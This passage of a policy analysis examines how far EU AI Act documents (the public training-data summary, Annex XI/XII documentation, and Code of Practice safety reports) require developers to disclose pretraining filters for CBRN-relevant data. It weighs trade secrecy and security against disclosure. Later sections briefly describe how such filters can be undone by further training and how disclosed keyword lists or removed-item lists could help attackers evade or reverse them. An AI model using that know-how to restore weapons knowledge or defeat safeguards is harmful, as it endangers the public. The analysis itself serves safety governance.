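Under the January wording, a provider with a hazard filter could hardly have left it out, since deleting hazardous documents shows that it does not want them in its training data. The provider would have had to disclose that the filter existed, roughly which subjects it covered, and what kind of method it used. This field would have distinguished the two EleutherAI models compared earlier, which differed only in their filtering, because the filtered model's summary would have mentioned biological hazards and a keyword blocklist. Under the July wording, both summaries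 could give the same answer.

The draft did not ask for thresholds or for the share of documents removed, and a provider could have described the unwanted content as vaguely as "unsafe material". Providers also did not have to list every measure taken by the people who compiled their datasets, so the summary might have left out some of those people's filters. The draft was a set of presentation slides, so the AI Office might have added exceptions when it wrote the full instructions.

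The European AI Office's consultation in the summer of 2024 drew about 430 responses. According to the Office's account of the results, providers opposed disclosing specific data treatment processes and warned that too much detail could create security vulnerabilities or harm their competitive position. Rightsholders and non-governmental organisations wanted a list of every work used, as well as information on "data-cleaning standards" for synthetic data and on measures to address risks to fundamental rights.

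Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation made the most detailed proposal on filtering. Under the model form in *Sufficiently detailed* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024), providers would have described their filtering methods in enough detail for readers to understand "the motivations behind using these methods". For filters that determine what enters a dataset, they would have included the measures used to set the cut-off point. They would also have explained how their processing might have changed the characteristics of the data. Honest answers would have revealed that a hazard filter existed, what it was for and how it worked, and possibly how strict it was.

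The two organisations thought the January draft was too weak. In Open Future's *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), they objected that it gave providers too much discretion by letting them decide what counted as "unwanted". They wanted more information on filtering, partly because it could help outsiders assess whether providers were trying to prevent harmful or discriminatory outputs. They did not mention weapons, but a hazard filter is one way of trying to prevent harmful outputs.

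The Commission presented the feedback on the draft on 21 March 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, right holders see feedback on EU template* that the Commission gave no details about next steps except that discussions would continue "at the political level". The final template, released in July, no longer included the field on unwanted content.

No public source seems to explain this change. The Commission gives its reason for asking about illegal content, but its notice and its General FAQ do not mention the earlier field. Member state representatives met three days after the feedback session, and the minutes in the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025) record only that the AI Office gave an update on the template. Open Future blamed "strong industry lobbying" for the loss of detail in the final form as a whole, but did not discuss this change.

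Pressure from providers is a plausible explanation, because they had opposed describing their data processing and the new wording protects their business practices. A change to the copyright field also fits. The January draft had asked how providers removed opted-out works after collecting the data. In section 3.1 of the final template, the equivalent question covers measures "before and during data collection". The AI Office thus asked less about later filtering even for copyright, which had attracted the most attention. This suggests a general reluctance to ask about filtering, and there is no sign that anyone specifically decided to keep hazard filters out of public view.

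The complaint about discretion may also have influenced the change, since "illegal" leaves less to the provider's judgement than "unwanted". But if the Commission was responding to Open Future and Mozilla, it fixed the problem by asking for less information, when they had wanted more. A third possibility is that officials wanted a closer link between the form and people's legal rights, but that was already the stated objective of the January draft, so it cannot explain the change by itself.

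### A form designed around copyright

The summary duty has been linked to legal rights from the start. Warso and colleagues trace Article 53(1)(d) to amendments that the European Parliament proposed after organisations representing authors and other rightholders raised concerns about AI training. According to Recital 107, which explains the duty, the summary should help people enforce their rights, and copyright holders are the only example given of such people. The recital suggests listing the main datasets and describing the other sources.

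This suits copyright holders, who usually want to know first whether a developer used a particular work. An author who finds a book or a website on the list can ask for payment, complain or sue. Material that the developer removed before training matters much less to copyright holders, except as part of the developer's defence.

A French government task force drew this distinction explicitly when it advised the culture ministry on what the template should contain. In *Report Task Force on the implementation of the European regulation*, Bensamoun, Ferreira and Pascal (2024) sided with rightsholders on many points and wanted providers to publish web addresses and collection dates. But they compared the training data to a list of ingredients and the provider's techniques to a recipe, and argued that only the ingredients had to be public. They counted filtering as part of the recipe, and acknowledged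 that a summary might therefore mention content that the provider had filtered out and never used. The provider would then have to prove this. A month later, the AI Office used the same comparison when it said that the template should "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe".

Copyright was also central to the drafting process. The AI Office presented its draft to the Code of Practice working group on copyright-related rules and asked the group for written comments. In early February 2025, the law firm Slaughter and May described the template as a battleground between developers and rightsholders. The firm's summary of the draft's third section covered the copyright measures but did not mention unwanted content.

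The public arguments that followed mostly concerned lists of sources. COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that providers opposed naming any of the websites they had scraped, while rightsholders and civil society organisations wanted complete lists of websites and datasets. In May, Creativity Works!'s *Creative & cultural sectors signal profound concerns and call on co-legislators* (2025) complained that the Commission was undermining the Act's copyright provisions. Neither account gave prominence to whether developers should disclose filters for weapons-relevant data.

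Copyright holders did not get all the disclosure they wanted about filtering either. Scottish Legal News' *The EU’s AI training data template* reports that the final template does not compel developers to disclose how they filtered scraped material to exclude reserved works. Section 3.1 does require them to describe the measures they used to respect opt-outs, so they can mainly leave out the details.

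There is good evidence that the summary is more than a copyright document. Open Future and Mozilla argued from the start that people have other legitimate reasons to want information about training data, and the Commission largely accepted this when it listed purposes beyond copyright in its notice. One is to help researchers evaluate a model's "implications and limitations" and the risks and harms associated with its data. A hazard filter is relevant to both, since it limits what a model knows and is meant to reduce the risk of misuse.

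This broader purpose could help a researcher argue for a generous reading of an unclear instruction, such as the one on partly used datasets in section 2. It helps less with section 3.2, because "illegal" cannot reasonably mean "lawful but dangerous". The researchers' purpose also refers to harms associated with "the data used", which does not obviously include data the provider removed. The European Commission says in the notice that it requires more specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights meaningfully. Warso and colleagues accept that the right to science does not oblige private companies to share their training data. A researcher who wants to know about a hazard filter can cite the notice when asking a provider to fill in section 3.3, but the provider can decline.

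## What must developers tell regulators and firms that build on their models?

The public summary is the only one of the three channels open to everyone, and a provider can complete it without mentioning a hazard filter. The other two are documents for regulators and for firms that build on the model. They cover how the provider prepared its data, whether or not the material it removed was illegal, so a hazard filter fits them much more naturally than the summary. Some providers of the most capable models also send the AI Office a report on their safety measures, where a filter counts as a safeguard.

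### What the two annexes require

Annex XI, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the minimum that documentation for regulators must contain. The provider must give the type and provenance of its training data and its "curation methodologies (e.g. cleaning, filtering, etc.)". It must also explain how it obtained and selected the data, and describe "all other measures to detect the unsuitability of data sources".

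The annex does not restrict "filtering" to spam, duplicates or illegal material, so the word covers hazard filtering. The phrase "all other measures" suggests that lawmakers saw selection as one way of dealing with unsuitable data. The parts of the list therefore overlap, and a provider that left its hazard filter out of all of them would have an incomplete file.

The annex is less clear about how much detail a provider must give. It requires a "detailed description" of the model's elements but only "relevant information" about its development, and all of this applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". That phrase probably requires a fuller account of the filter when a model could help someone make a weapon, but the provider of a small model could also use it to justify describing the filter in only a sentence or two.

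Developers must tell firms that build on their models less than they must tell regulators. Annex XII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu also reproduces, covers the type and provenance of the data and the curation methodologies, but not how the provider selected the data or looked for unsuitable sources. Unlike the annex for regulators, it doesn't list cleaning and filtering as examples of curation, but "curation methodologies" almost certainly means the same in both annexes.

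This list is a minimum, and Article 53(1)(b) separately entitles downstream firms to a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. That includes gaps in its knowledge of virology, but a provider can describe a gap without giving the cause. It might tell a company making software for infectious-disease laboratories that the model is "unreliable on the molecular biology of some pathogens". The company could then choose another model, but it would not know that the provider had deliberately removed the literature. It might even train the model on virology papers to fill the gap, and so restore some of the knowledge that the filter was meant to keep out.

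### The Model Documentation Form

The July 2025 Code of Practice, which providers may voluntarily follow to show compliance, combines both annexes into a single form. The form is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, which lists Nuria Oliver as the working group's co-chair and Rishi Bommasani as its vice-chair. Tick-boxes beside each field show who should receive the answer. Signatories must document everything on the form but may use their own format.

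These are the fields where a hazard filter might appear:

| Field | Recommended length | Regulators | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation methodologies | 300 words | On request | Yes |
| How data was obtained and selected | 300 words | On request | No |
| Measures to detect unsuitability of data sources | 400 words | On request | No |
| Decision rationale for key design choices in training | 200 words | On request | No |
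| Number of data points | A figure | On request | No |

The provider keeps this information in its own files, which it must retain for ten years after the model goes on the market. Regulators, meaning the AI Office and the national authorities, see it only when the AI Office requests it, either on its own initiative or for a national authority. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and it may cover only items strictly necessary for the regulator's task at that time.

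Downstream providers should receive their part of the form without having to ask, though in practice they may need to. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page says that the company publishes its training-data summaries, but it directs customers who want model documentation to a contact form.

The Code also encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the documentation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of AI models for the German public sector, did not find signatories more open about training data than other developers. Across 39 models, those from signatories scored 45.1% for transparency about training and data, and the rest scored 51.2%. The researchers think the second group did better because it contains more models with downloadable weights, whose developers have to document more. The comparison therefore doesn't show that signing makes a company more secretive.

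### Does the filter belong under data curation?

In the curation field, the provider gives a "general description" of how it processed the data it acquired into training data. The form's examples are cleaning, normalisation (such as splitting text into tokens) and augmentation (such as translating text into another language and back). Its example of cleaning is "filtering out irrelevant content such as advertisements".

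The field covers the processing as a whole. A hazard filter is one of the steps between the data a provider acquires and the data it trains on, so an accurate description has to include it somehow. A provider might object that a virology paper is not irrelevant in the way an advertisement is, but the advertisement is only an example.

A provider's description of its hazard filter could be very brief. The provider has about 300 words in the curation field to cover every step, perhaps including deduplication, language detection and several quality filters. It could fairly reduce the hazard filter to "removal of unsafe content". The provider must therefore acknowledge that it filters for safety, but need not say that the filter concerns weapons.

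This matters most to downstream firms, because they receive no other field about data processing. Two other fields could help them indirectly. In one, the provider describes either intended or prohibited uses. In the other, it describes the kinds of product that firms either can or should not build with the model. A provider that had removed most of the virology literature might warn against using the model in infectious-disease software. But it could instead list only suitable products, such as customer-service assistants and coding tools, and the laboratory company would not learn that the literature was missing.

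The laboratory company's best option is to ask the provider. Signatories must provide further information if a downstream firm needs it to understand the capabilities and limitations that matter for its product and to comply with the AI Act. They normally have 14 days to respond, and they may protect their trade secrets. The laboratory company has a good case for asking whether the provider filtered out material on pathogens, but a firm building a hotel-booking assistant does not.

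### Does it belong under data selection?

This field of the Model Documentation Form covers the "data selection practices" that Section 3.2 of the public template excludes, since the provider must describe "the methods used to obtain and select" its data. A keyword list and a classifier used to decide which documents enter the training set are selection methods in the ordinary sense.

The answer should also be more informative than the one under curation, because the form does not limit it to a "general" description and it is hard to describe a selection method without saying what it selects for or against. A truthful answer should therefore reveal that the filter exists, which subjects it covers and broadly how it works. The field does not require the threshold, the share of documents removed or a list of them.

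Even a narrower reading of this field would not justify leaving the filter off the form. Because the form pairs "select" with "obtain", a provider could reasonably argue that the field covers only the choice of sources, such as deciding to license one archive and crawl another, and that removing documents afterwards is curation. But curation has its own field, so the provider would have to disclose the filter there, though it could describe it more vaguely.

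The same field covers the "methods and resources used to annotate data", though a provider could leave out labels used only to train the filter, as it can in the public summary.

### Is weapons-relevant data "unsuitable"?

The third field has the wording that is hardest to apply to a hazard filter, though it looks like the obvious place to disclose one. There the provider describes any methods it used "to detect the presence of unsuitable data sources considering the model's intended uses". The form lists examples "including but not limited to" illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and personal data that would lead to unlawful processing, so other kinds of data can count. But none of the examples concerns weapons, and all four raise legal problems that a published virology paper does not.

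Whether the field covers this kind of removal depends largely on what "intended uses" means for a model that can do almost anything. If the provider expects vaccine researchers to use its model, the paper on how H5N1 bird flu spreads between mammals suits an intended use. The provider removed the paper because it could help someone make a weapon, which is a use the provider does not intend. On this reading, the field does not cover the removal.

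On a broader reading, it does. The form lets providers describe their intended uses by listing the ones they prohibit, so a provider that bans weapons development could consider material unsuitable if it would mainly serve that use. Detailed instructions for producing a nerve agent would count as unsuitable under either reading, because they have little value for anything the provider wants its model to do. The bird flu paper is harder to classify because it has both intended and prohibited uses.

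The word "sources" in the form cannot refer only to whole sites or datasets, because the form's own examples are kinds of content that can turn up on an otherwise acceptable website. This makes it a weaker objection if a provider also argues that its filter detects hazardous documents, not unsuitable "sources", as it might.

A provider could therefore in good faith leave a filter for lawful weapons-relevant data out of this field, although the better reading is that a filter aimed at weapons instructions belongs there. Annex XI refers to "unsuitability" without mentioning intended uses, and signing the Code does not conclusively prove that a provider has complied with the Act. A provider that relies on the narrow reading should still describe the filter elsewhere on the form.

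The last two fields in the table add little. A provider would explain its reasons for filtering under "decision rationale" only if it considered the filter a key design choice. The number of data points would not reveal the filter, because providers need only report it to the AI Office to two significant figures. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens would still round to 15 trillion after losing 1%.

### How the form lost the word "harmful"

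The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, still used wording that suited hazard filters better. In its "harmful data" field, providers would describe any methods used to address "illegal or harmful content in the training data". The only examples were child sexual abuse material and intimate images. Personal data had a separate field.

The field listed "harmful" as an alternative to "illegal", so it clearly covered some lawful material. A provider could have argued that a scientific paper is not harmful content because the harm comes from what a reader does with it. But that argument would have been awkward for a developer that had removed documents because they could help someone cause mass casualties.

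*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to this field. It argued that requiring providers to describe their methods for addressing harmful content and personal data was inconsistent with the Act, which refers to detecting "unsuitability". It proposed limiting the field to cases where the methods were technically feasible and unsuitability was legally clearer, such as child sexual abuse material. Under that proposal, a provider would almost certainly not have had to mention a filter for lawful virology papers.

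The paper has no named author. Lobbyregister's entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024) lists it among the submissions of Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, Microsoft's German subsidiary, which sent it to the economics ministry on 8 April 2025. The entry does not show whether Microsoft wrote the paper alone.

The final form, published in July, no longer contained the word "harmful". The drafters merged the fields on harmful and personal data, adopted the Act's term "unsuitable" and added a reference to intended uses. They also replaced "address" with "detect".

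| | March 2025 draft | July 2025 form |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider looks for | Illegal or harmful content | Unsuitable data sources |
| Standard | None stated | The model's intended uses |
| Lawful but dangerous material | Covered if "harmful" | Covered if unsuitable for those uses |
| Are the examples exhaustive? | No | No |

The change matches part of what the paper proposed, but this is weak evidence that the paper caused it. The drafters did not narrow the field to child sexual abuse material and kept personal data in it. They also kept other items that the paper proposed removing, including the methods used to generate synthetic data and the computing power used to run the model. The drafters might well have brought the form closer to the Act's vocabulary without prompting, and other companies may have made the same point.

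The effect on hazard filtering was also limited, because the wording on curation and selection stayed almost the same. A provider can now dispute whether its filter belongs in the field on unsuitable sources, but it still has to address the other two fields.

### Safety reports for the most capable models

For models with systemic risk, a separate chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: CBRN weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a model. Hazard filters address the weapons and cyberattack risks.

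The chapter also lists examples of safety mitigations, starting with "filtering and cleaning training data". The drafters illustrate it with data that might give a model bad tendencies, such as written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. They don't mention weapons here, but removing data to keep a model from learning about pathogens is also filtering for safety, so it belongs in the same category.

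Filtering training data counts as a mitigation because the Code expressly includes it in its examples. A developer could argue that its filter came too early to count, since developers usually filter data before the large pre-training run and Commission guidelines place the beginning of a model's lifecycle "at the start of the large pre-training run". However, the Code's examples rule out that argument. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, quotes the guidelines in a footnote.

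Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must prepare a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The report must describe "all safety mitigations implemented", explain why they are appropriate, and set out their limitations. An appropriate mitigation must be robust enough against people who try to defeat it, for example by training the model further. Because the report must cover all mitigations, a signatory has little room to omit a filter. Calling the filter ordinary data cleaning would be hard to defend if its purpose was to make the model worse at helping with weapons.

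The requirement to discuss robustness and limitations could produce more useful information than any field on the documentation form. A provider whose filter had the same weaknesses as O'Brien and colleagues' would have to report that further training could undo the filter's effect and that the model could still use hazardous information in a prompt. The provider could report this without giving the classifier's threshold, but the AI Office would struggle to judge whether the filter was appropriate without knowing roughly how strict it was.

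A filter is also harder to test than most other safeguards. The Model Report must compare the risks the model poses with its mitigations in place to those it poses when "fully elicited", meaning that testers have tried to bring out everything it can do. Testers can use a version of the model that has not learned to refuse dangerous requests, but they cannot switch off a pretraining filter, because every version lacks the removed material. To measure the filter's effect, the provider would have to train a second, unfiltered model, as O'Brien and colleagues did, or try to restore the missing knowledge. The Code does not specifically require either.

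Unlike the documentation form, the Model Report goes to the AI Office without a request, normally by the day the model goes on the market. The provider may redact it only where national security law requires this. If the AI Office believes the provider is acting in good faith, the provider can submit the full report up to 15 business days late. It must send an interim report first, but that report doesn't have to describe safety mitigations, so the AI Office might not learn about a filter until the model had been available for three weeks. Signatories must also keep a detailed description of their mitigations in case the AI Office requests it.

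These commitments bind only companies that signed the chapter. According to *MÖVE*, Meta declined to sign the Code, while xAI agreed to sign only the chapter on safety and security. xAI has therefore committed to reporting its mitigations but not to completing the documentation form. Annex XI still applies to both companies. For models with systemic risk, the annex adds items on evaluation, adversarial testing and adaptations such as fine-tuning. None of these specifically covers filtering pretraining data, so a developer outside the Code would mainly describe a hazard filter under the general items on curation and selection.

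### What the public sees of the safety reports

Signatories must publish summaries of their framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The framework describes how the company manages these risks across its models. Signatories can remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Model Report summary must include a high-level description of the mitigations, but a provider can skip this summary if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process.

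If a summary is necessary, a provider that relied on a CBRN filter should normally mention the filter, though one sentence would be enough. A high-level description that covered refusals and monitoring but not the filter would be incomplete.

The framework summaries give less reason to expect even that. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the company's public summary under the Code. Its section on safety mitigations says that OpenAI adapts its measures to each model's capabilities and how it releases the model. It mentions monitoring after release, automated classifiers and human review, but not the filtering of training data. This omission does not show that OpenAI has stopped filtering or withheld information about a filter from the AI Office, because a framework describes a company's general procedures, and a filter used on a particular model belongs in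 that model's report.

A framework can still mention filtering only briefly. In the August 2025 version of METR's example framework for an imaginary developer, the summary lists "training data filtering" among the safety mitigations. The corresponding passage in the November version refers only to "sufficient safety mitigations". Both could be acceptable, because the Code allows frameworks to describe their measures at a high level.

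### One filter in three documents

An invented case shows how much the disclosure documents differ. A company that had signed the whole Code trained a model with systemic risk on 15 trillion tokens. Before pretraining, it ran a keyword list covering biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which flagged 8% of the training documents. A classifier then examined the flagged documents and removed 0.9% of the corpus. A few hundred of the removed documents were terrorist manuals, and the rest were lawful papers, textbooks and forum posts. The company's later tests found that further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text restored most of the lost knowledge.

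In the public summary, the company writes, "We use keyword lists and classifiers to remove terrorist content." If it trained on large public datasets, it may add that it selected documents with "automated quality and safety classifiers". Both statements are true, but a reader can't learn from either that the company removed scientific papers about weapons-relevant subjects.

In the downstream documentation, the provider writes, "We removed duplicates, low-quality text and unsafe content." This probably satisfies the curation field. The laboratory-software company suspects a gap and asks about pathogens. The provider answers that the model has limited knowledge of "certain high-risk areas of virology". This tells the company more than the public learns, and may be all it needs to decide whether to use the model.

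The AI Office first receives the Model Report, in which the company states that it used keywords and a classifier to filter CBRN hazards from its pretraining data. The company also reports the result of the further training, because that result is a limitation of the safeguard. If the AI Office then requests the documentation form, the company describes the filter again in the selection field, as part of the data pipeline.

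| What the reader learns | Public summary | Downstream documentation | AI Office's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a hazard filter exists | Not clearly | Only as "unsafe content" | Yes |
| Subjects covered | No | Partly, if the firm asks | Yes |
| Method | Only for terrorist content | No | Yes |
| Strictness | No | No | Probably, at least on request |
| Items removed | No | No | Only if the AI Office needs them and asks |

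The AI Office's advantage depends on the kind of model. If this model were not in the systemic-risk class, the company would not file a Model Report, and the AI Office would have to request the documentation to learn about the filter. If the company also released the model under a qualifying open-source licence, the public summary would be the only one of these documents still required.

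## Can trade secrecy or security justify silence about a filter?

Developers give two main reasons for saying little about their training data. Disclosure could reveal trade secrets to competitors, and it could help people misuse a model. Both are good reasons to withhold the details of a hazard filter, but much weaker reasons for refusing to say that a filter exists. They probably do not excuse leaving a question in the public template blank.

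### The balance inside the template

Under Recital 107, the public summary should take "due account" of the need to protect trade secrets. The European Commission provided that protection by choosing which details to require, rather than by letting providers leave out anything they consider secret. It says in its notice that it weighed openness against secrecy in making this choice, and that the result protects sensitive information about data sources and curation.

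The weighing explains why the template requires much more detail about some data than about others. Providers must disclose little about licensed data, for example, because the rightsholders already know what they licensed, and more about public datasets, which anyone can download.

A provider can therefore keep its filter's threshold and keyword list private without proving that they are trade secrets, because no field requires them. The case is harder if a provider accepts that its filter falls under the instruction to "indicate the general approach" to selecting parts of a large public dataset, but leaves the answer blank and cites secrecy.

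The provider can reasonably argue that the Commission wrote one template for every company without seeing any particular company's secrets, so the balance it struck between disclosure and secrecy could be wrong in an unusual case. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects the freedom to conduct a business, and a court could find that a field in the template goes beyond the "summary" the Act requires. A month before the template appeared, Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright compliance and confidentiality* (2025) reported that AI companies feared the disclosure duty would expose their trade secrets.

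The argument against the provider is stronger. The European Commission describes the template as mandatory and the only guidance for preparing summaries. In certain fields, its notice lets providers give only information that is relevant, necessary and practicable to obtain. The Commission doesn't mention secrecy in that allowance or in the one for gaps in older models' summaries. It had already considered the interest in secrecy when writing the questions, so a provider that withheld a required answer as secret would be counting that interest twice.

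Even if secrecy did justify withholding an answer, the provider should say that it has withheld one. Otherwise a blank could mean that the provider selected nothing, forgot the question, or has something to hide. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, recommend that providers state when they have no information for a field or when it does not apply. The same practice would suit answers withheld for secrecy.

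AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template requires this. The lab does not report that any provider cited trade secrecy as the reason.

### Is a filter a trade secret?

The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), sets three conditions for information to count as a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

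Knowledge of what a developer excluded can meet these conditions. The definition does not require the information to describe something the company uses, and lawyers call knowledge of what to avoid "negative know-how". For example, a developer might spend months learning which documents it can delete without damaging its model's ordinary chemistry knowledge, and a competitor might pay for that information.

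One argument for openness strengthens the claim to trade secrecy. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* argues that summaries would reveal no meaningful secrets, because all the major providers train on roughly the same public data. If so, how they select from that data is one of the few things that still sets them apart. Giulia Maienza of the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also writes that the competitive edge of AI systems lies in how developers train them (*Trade secrets in the AI era*).

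But a filter is not a single piece of information, and the answer changes across the five levels of disclosure.

| Level | Is it secret? | Does secrecy give it commercial value? | Trade-secret claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Often, for a particular model | Very little | Weak |
| Subjects | Often, for a particular model | Little | Weak |
| Method | The general technique is public; the exact design may not be | Yes, for the exact design | Weak for the technique, strong for the design |
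| Strictness | Usually | Some, mainly alongside the design | Moderate |
| Items | Yes, as a collection | Yes | Strong |

If a company writes "We removed CBRN material from our pretraining data," a competitor learns that the company did something researchers have already described in print. The competitor cannot use the sentence to build a filter or to tell how well the company's filter works. If the company has already published the same fact elsewhere, as OpenAI did for its 2025 open-weight model, a trade secrecy claim fails completely because the information is no longer secret.

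A provider's best reply comes from the Directive's recitals, which treat information as commercially valuable if disclosing it would harm a company's business interests or ability to compete. Laboratories might buy from a competitor if they learned that a model had gaps in virology. However, that harm would come from customers learning about a limitation of the product, and the AI Act already entitles firms that build on a model to understand its limitations. The provider therefore has a weak, though not impossible, case for protecting the mere existence of a filter.

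Trade secrecy may protect the details of a company's filter, but probably not a general description of its method. In Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), Zuzanna Warso and Maximilian Gahntz argue that publicly available filtering tools are unlikely to count as secret. They accept that details of how a company collects data may deserve protection even where a general description does not, and the same distinction works for filters. Running a keyword list and then a classifier is a published technique, but the Trade Secrets Directive also protects the "precise configuration and assembly" of known parts, which could cover a company's own keywords, its labelled examples and the classifier it trained on them.

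A threshold means little by itself, because another developer's classifier would score the same documents differently. The share of documents removed is easier to compare across companies, and a competitor could learn a little more from it, such as how much data to expect to lose to filtering.

The list of removed items has the strongest claim to trade secrecy, even if every document on it is freely available online. Information can be secret "as a body", and a competitor could use the list to train its own classifier without paying experts to label documents.

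Both sides of the policy debate have tended to skip this sorting. Bensamoun and colleagues treated all filtering methods as part of the secret recipe. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, wanted providers' secrets protected "at all costs", a phrase Open Future quotes and disputes. In *Gutting AI transparency in the name of deregulation will not help Europe*, Open Future complained that developers had done little to clarify which specific information they considered secret.

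Trade-secret status would not by itself justify silence about a filter. The Trade Secrets Directive mainly protects companies from people who take or misuse their secrets, and Article 1(2)(b) preserves EU rules that require companies to disclose secrets in the public interest. A clear instruction to disclose therefore still applies, though a provider can cite the Directive to argue for a narrow reading of an unclear one.

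### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's highest court considered a similar conflict in February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor credit risk. She wanted to know how the assessment worked, but the agency cited trade secrecy as a reason not to tell her.

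The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The agency did not have to give her the algorithm, and in the Court's view, a complex formula would not be a clear enough explanation.

The Court also held that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the competent authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access where it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because EU law requires a case-by-case decision.

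The ruling gives a researcher no right to information about a hazard filter, because it depends on Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets people ask about automated decisions that significantly affect them. A virologist whose papers a developer deleted from its training data would struggle to show such an effect, and a journalist asking on the public's behalf would have no claim. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires a provider to publish a summary but gives individuals no similar right to demand further explanation.

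The Court's reasoning still supports the idea that a company should not be the final judge of its own secrecy claim. This fits the AI Act well, because the AI Office can already request the underlying information. The reasoning also suggests that secrecy should be a reason to give less detail before it is a reason to give no answer. "We used a classifier to remove hazardous biology" is the kind of explanation of principle the Court had in mind, whereas the classifier itself is closer to the algorithm that Dun & Bradstreet could keep secret.

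A provider might also argue from the ruling that, because the Court required case-by-case balancing, the Commission cannot settle every secrecy claim in advance with a standard form. But the ruling concerned a different situation, in which a national law cut back a right granted by EU law. Even if the comparison held, the provider would have to take its answer to the AI Office and explain the problem, and would have no basis for leaving the field blank without comment.

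### Could a journalist obtain the regulator's file?

The confidentiality rules in *Article 78* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) cover information that a provider gives the AI Office. The Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets, public and national security interests, and the effectiveness of inspections and investigations. They may request only data that is "strictly necessary", must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it.

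Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that under this arrangement regulators face a high and undefined threshold, while companies can often block access merely by asserting confidentiality. The Act does not define "strictly necessary", but Article 78 does not let a company refuse a lawful request from the AI Office because the answer is secret. It sets rules for how regulators handle the secrets they receive, so it is a much bigger obstacle for the public than for the AI Office.

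An outsider could request documents under the EU's general access rules. Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to access documents held by the EU institutions, including those sent by companies. It does not oblige the Commission to collect new documents or answer questions.

The Commission must therefore already have the document. It receives technical documentation only on request, and its first formal requests may not have brought in much about hazard filters. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright compliance, and some developers of the most advanced models about subjects such as preventing model theft and monitoring how people use their models. A safety report from a signatory of the Code of Practice is a better target, since signatories must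 submit these reports without a request.

The Commission would then consider the exceptions in Regulation 1049/2001. It must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, even if there is a competing public interest. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A detailed account of a CBRN filter could fall under all three exceptions.

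The case law is mixed. In merger and cartel cases, the EU courts have let the Commission presume that the documents in its file are confidential without examining each one. In 2020, however, the Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a redacted clinical study report, after the company that submitted it failed to show how releasing particular passages would harm its interests. An AI safety report resembles a competition file because the Act has confidentiality rules that cover it, but it also resembles a clinical study report because it contains evidence about the safety of a product that the public uses.

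A request for a whole safety report would probably fail. A researcher would do better to request only the passage that lists the types of mitigation, because the Commission must normally release any part of a document that no exception covers. Releasing a line that says a company filtered CBRN material from its training data should cause little commercial or security harm. The Commission could still refuse if the courts allowed it to presume that the whole report was confidential.

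Article 78 makes an exception for cases covered by Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include press freedom and whistleblowing. The exception is more useful to a journalist who already has a leaked document than to one asking the Commission for it.

### When disclosure helps an attacker

Security is a separate argument from trade secrecy, because information can be dangerous without having any commercial value. Providers raised it in the 2024 consultation. The European AI Office recorded their warning in a single line, with no example and no mention of hazard filters, but disclosing a filter could plausibly create a security risk.

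Publishing the list of removed items is the clearest danger. It would give someone looking for weapons information a reading list that a developer had compiled with expert help. It would also help people undo the filter on a model whose weights they can download. Undoing the filter takes little computing power, so the harder part may be finding suitable text, which the list would identify.

An attacker might need only a small part of the list. A developer that filters out 0.9% of a 15-trillion-token corpus removes 135 billion tokens. The longest attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used about 300 million, or roughly 0.2% of that. Much of a real list would be harmless material removed by mistake, which would slow an attacker down. Publishing the classifier's scores with the list would remove that obstacle, because the attacker could start with the highest-scoring items.

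Publishing exact keywords or a working classifier carries a smaller risk. Keywords can serve as search terms, and someone who wanted hazardous text to reach future models could reword it until it passed the classifier. Publishing the share of documents removed would barely help an attacker, but it helps readers distinguish a strict filter from a token one.

If a developer says that it filtered biology and chemistry but not cyber weapons, researchers know which safeguards to test and laboratories know where to expect gaps. The developer also tells attackers which subjects it did not filter, but they could learn much the same by questioning the model, and they already know that nerve agents and pathogens are dangerous. The disclosure therefore saves them only a little effort, especially with open models, whose refusals are easy to remove.

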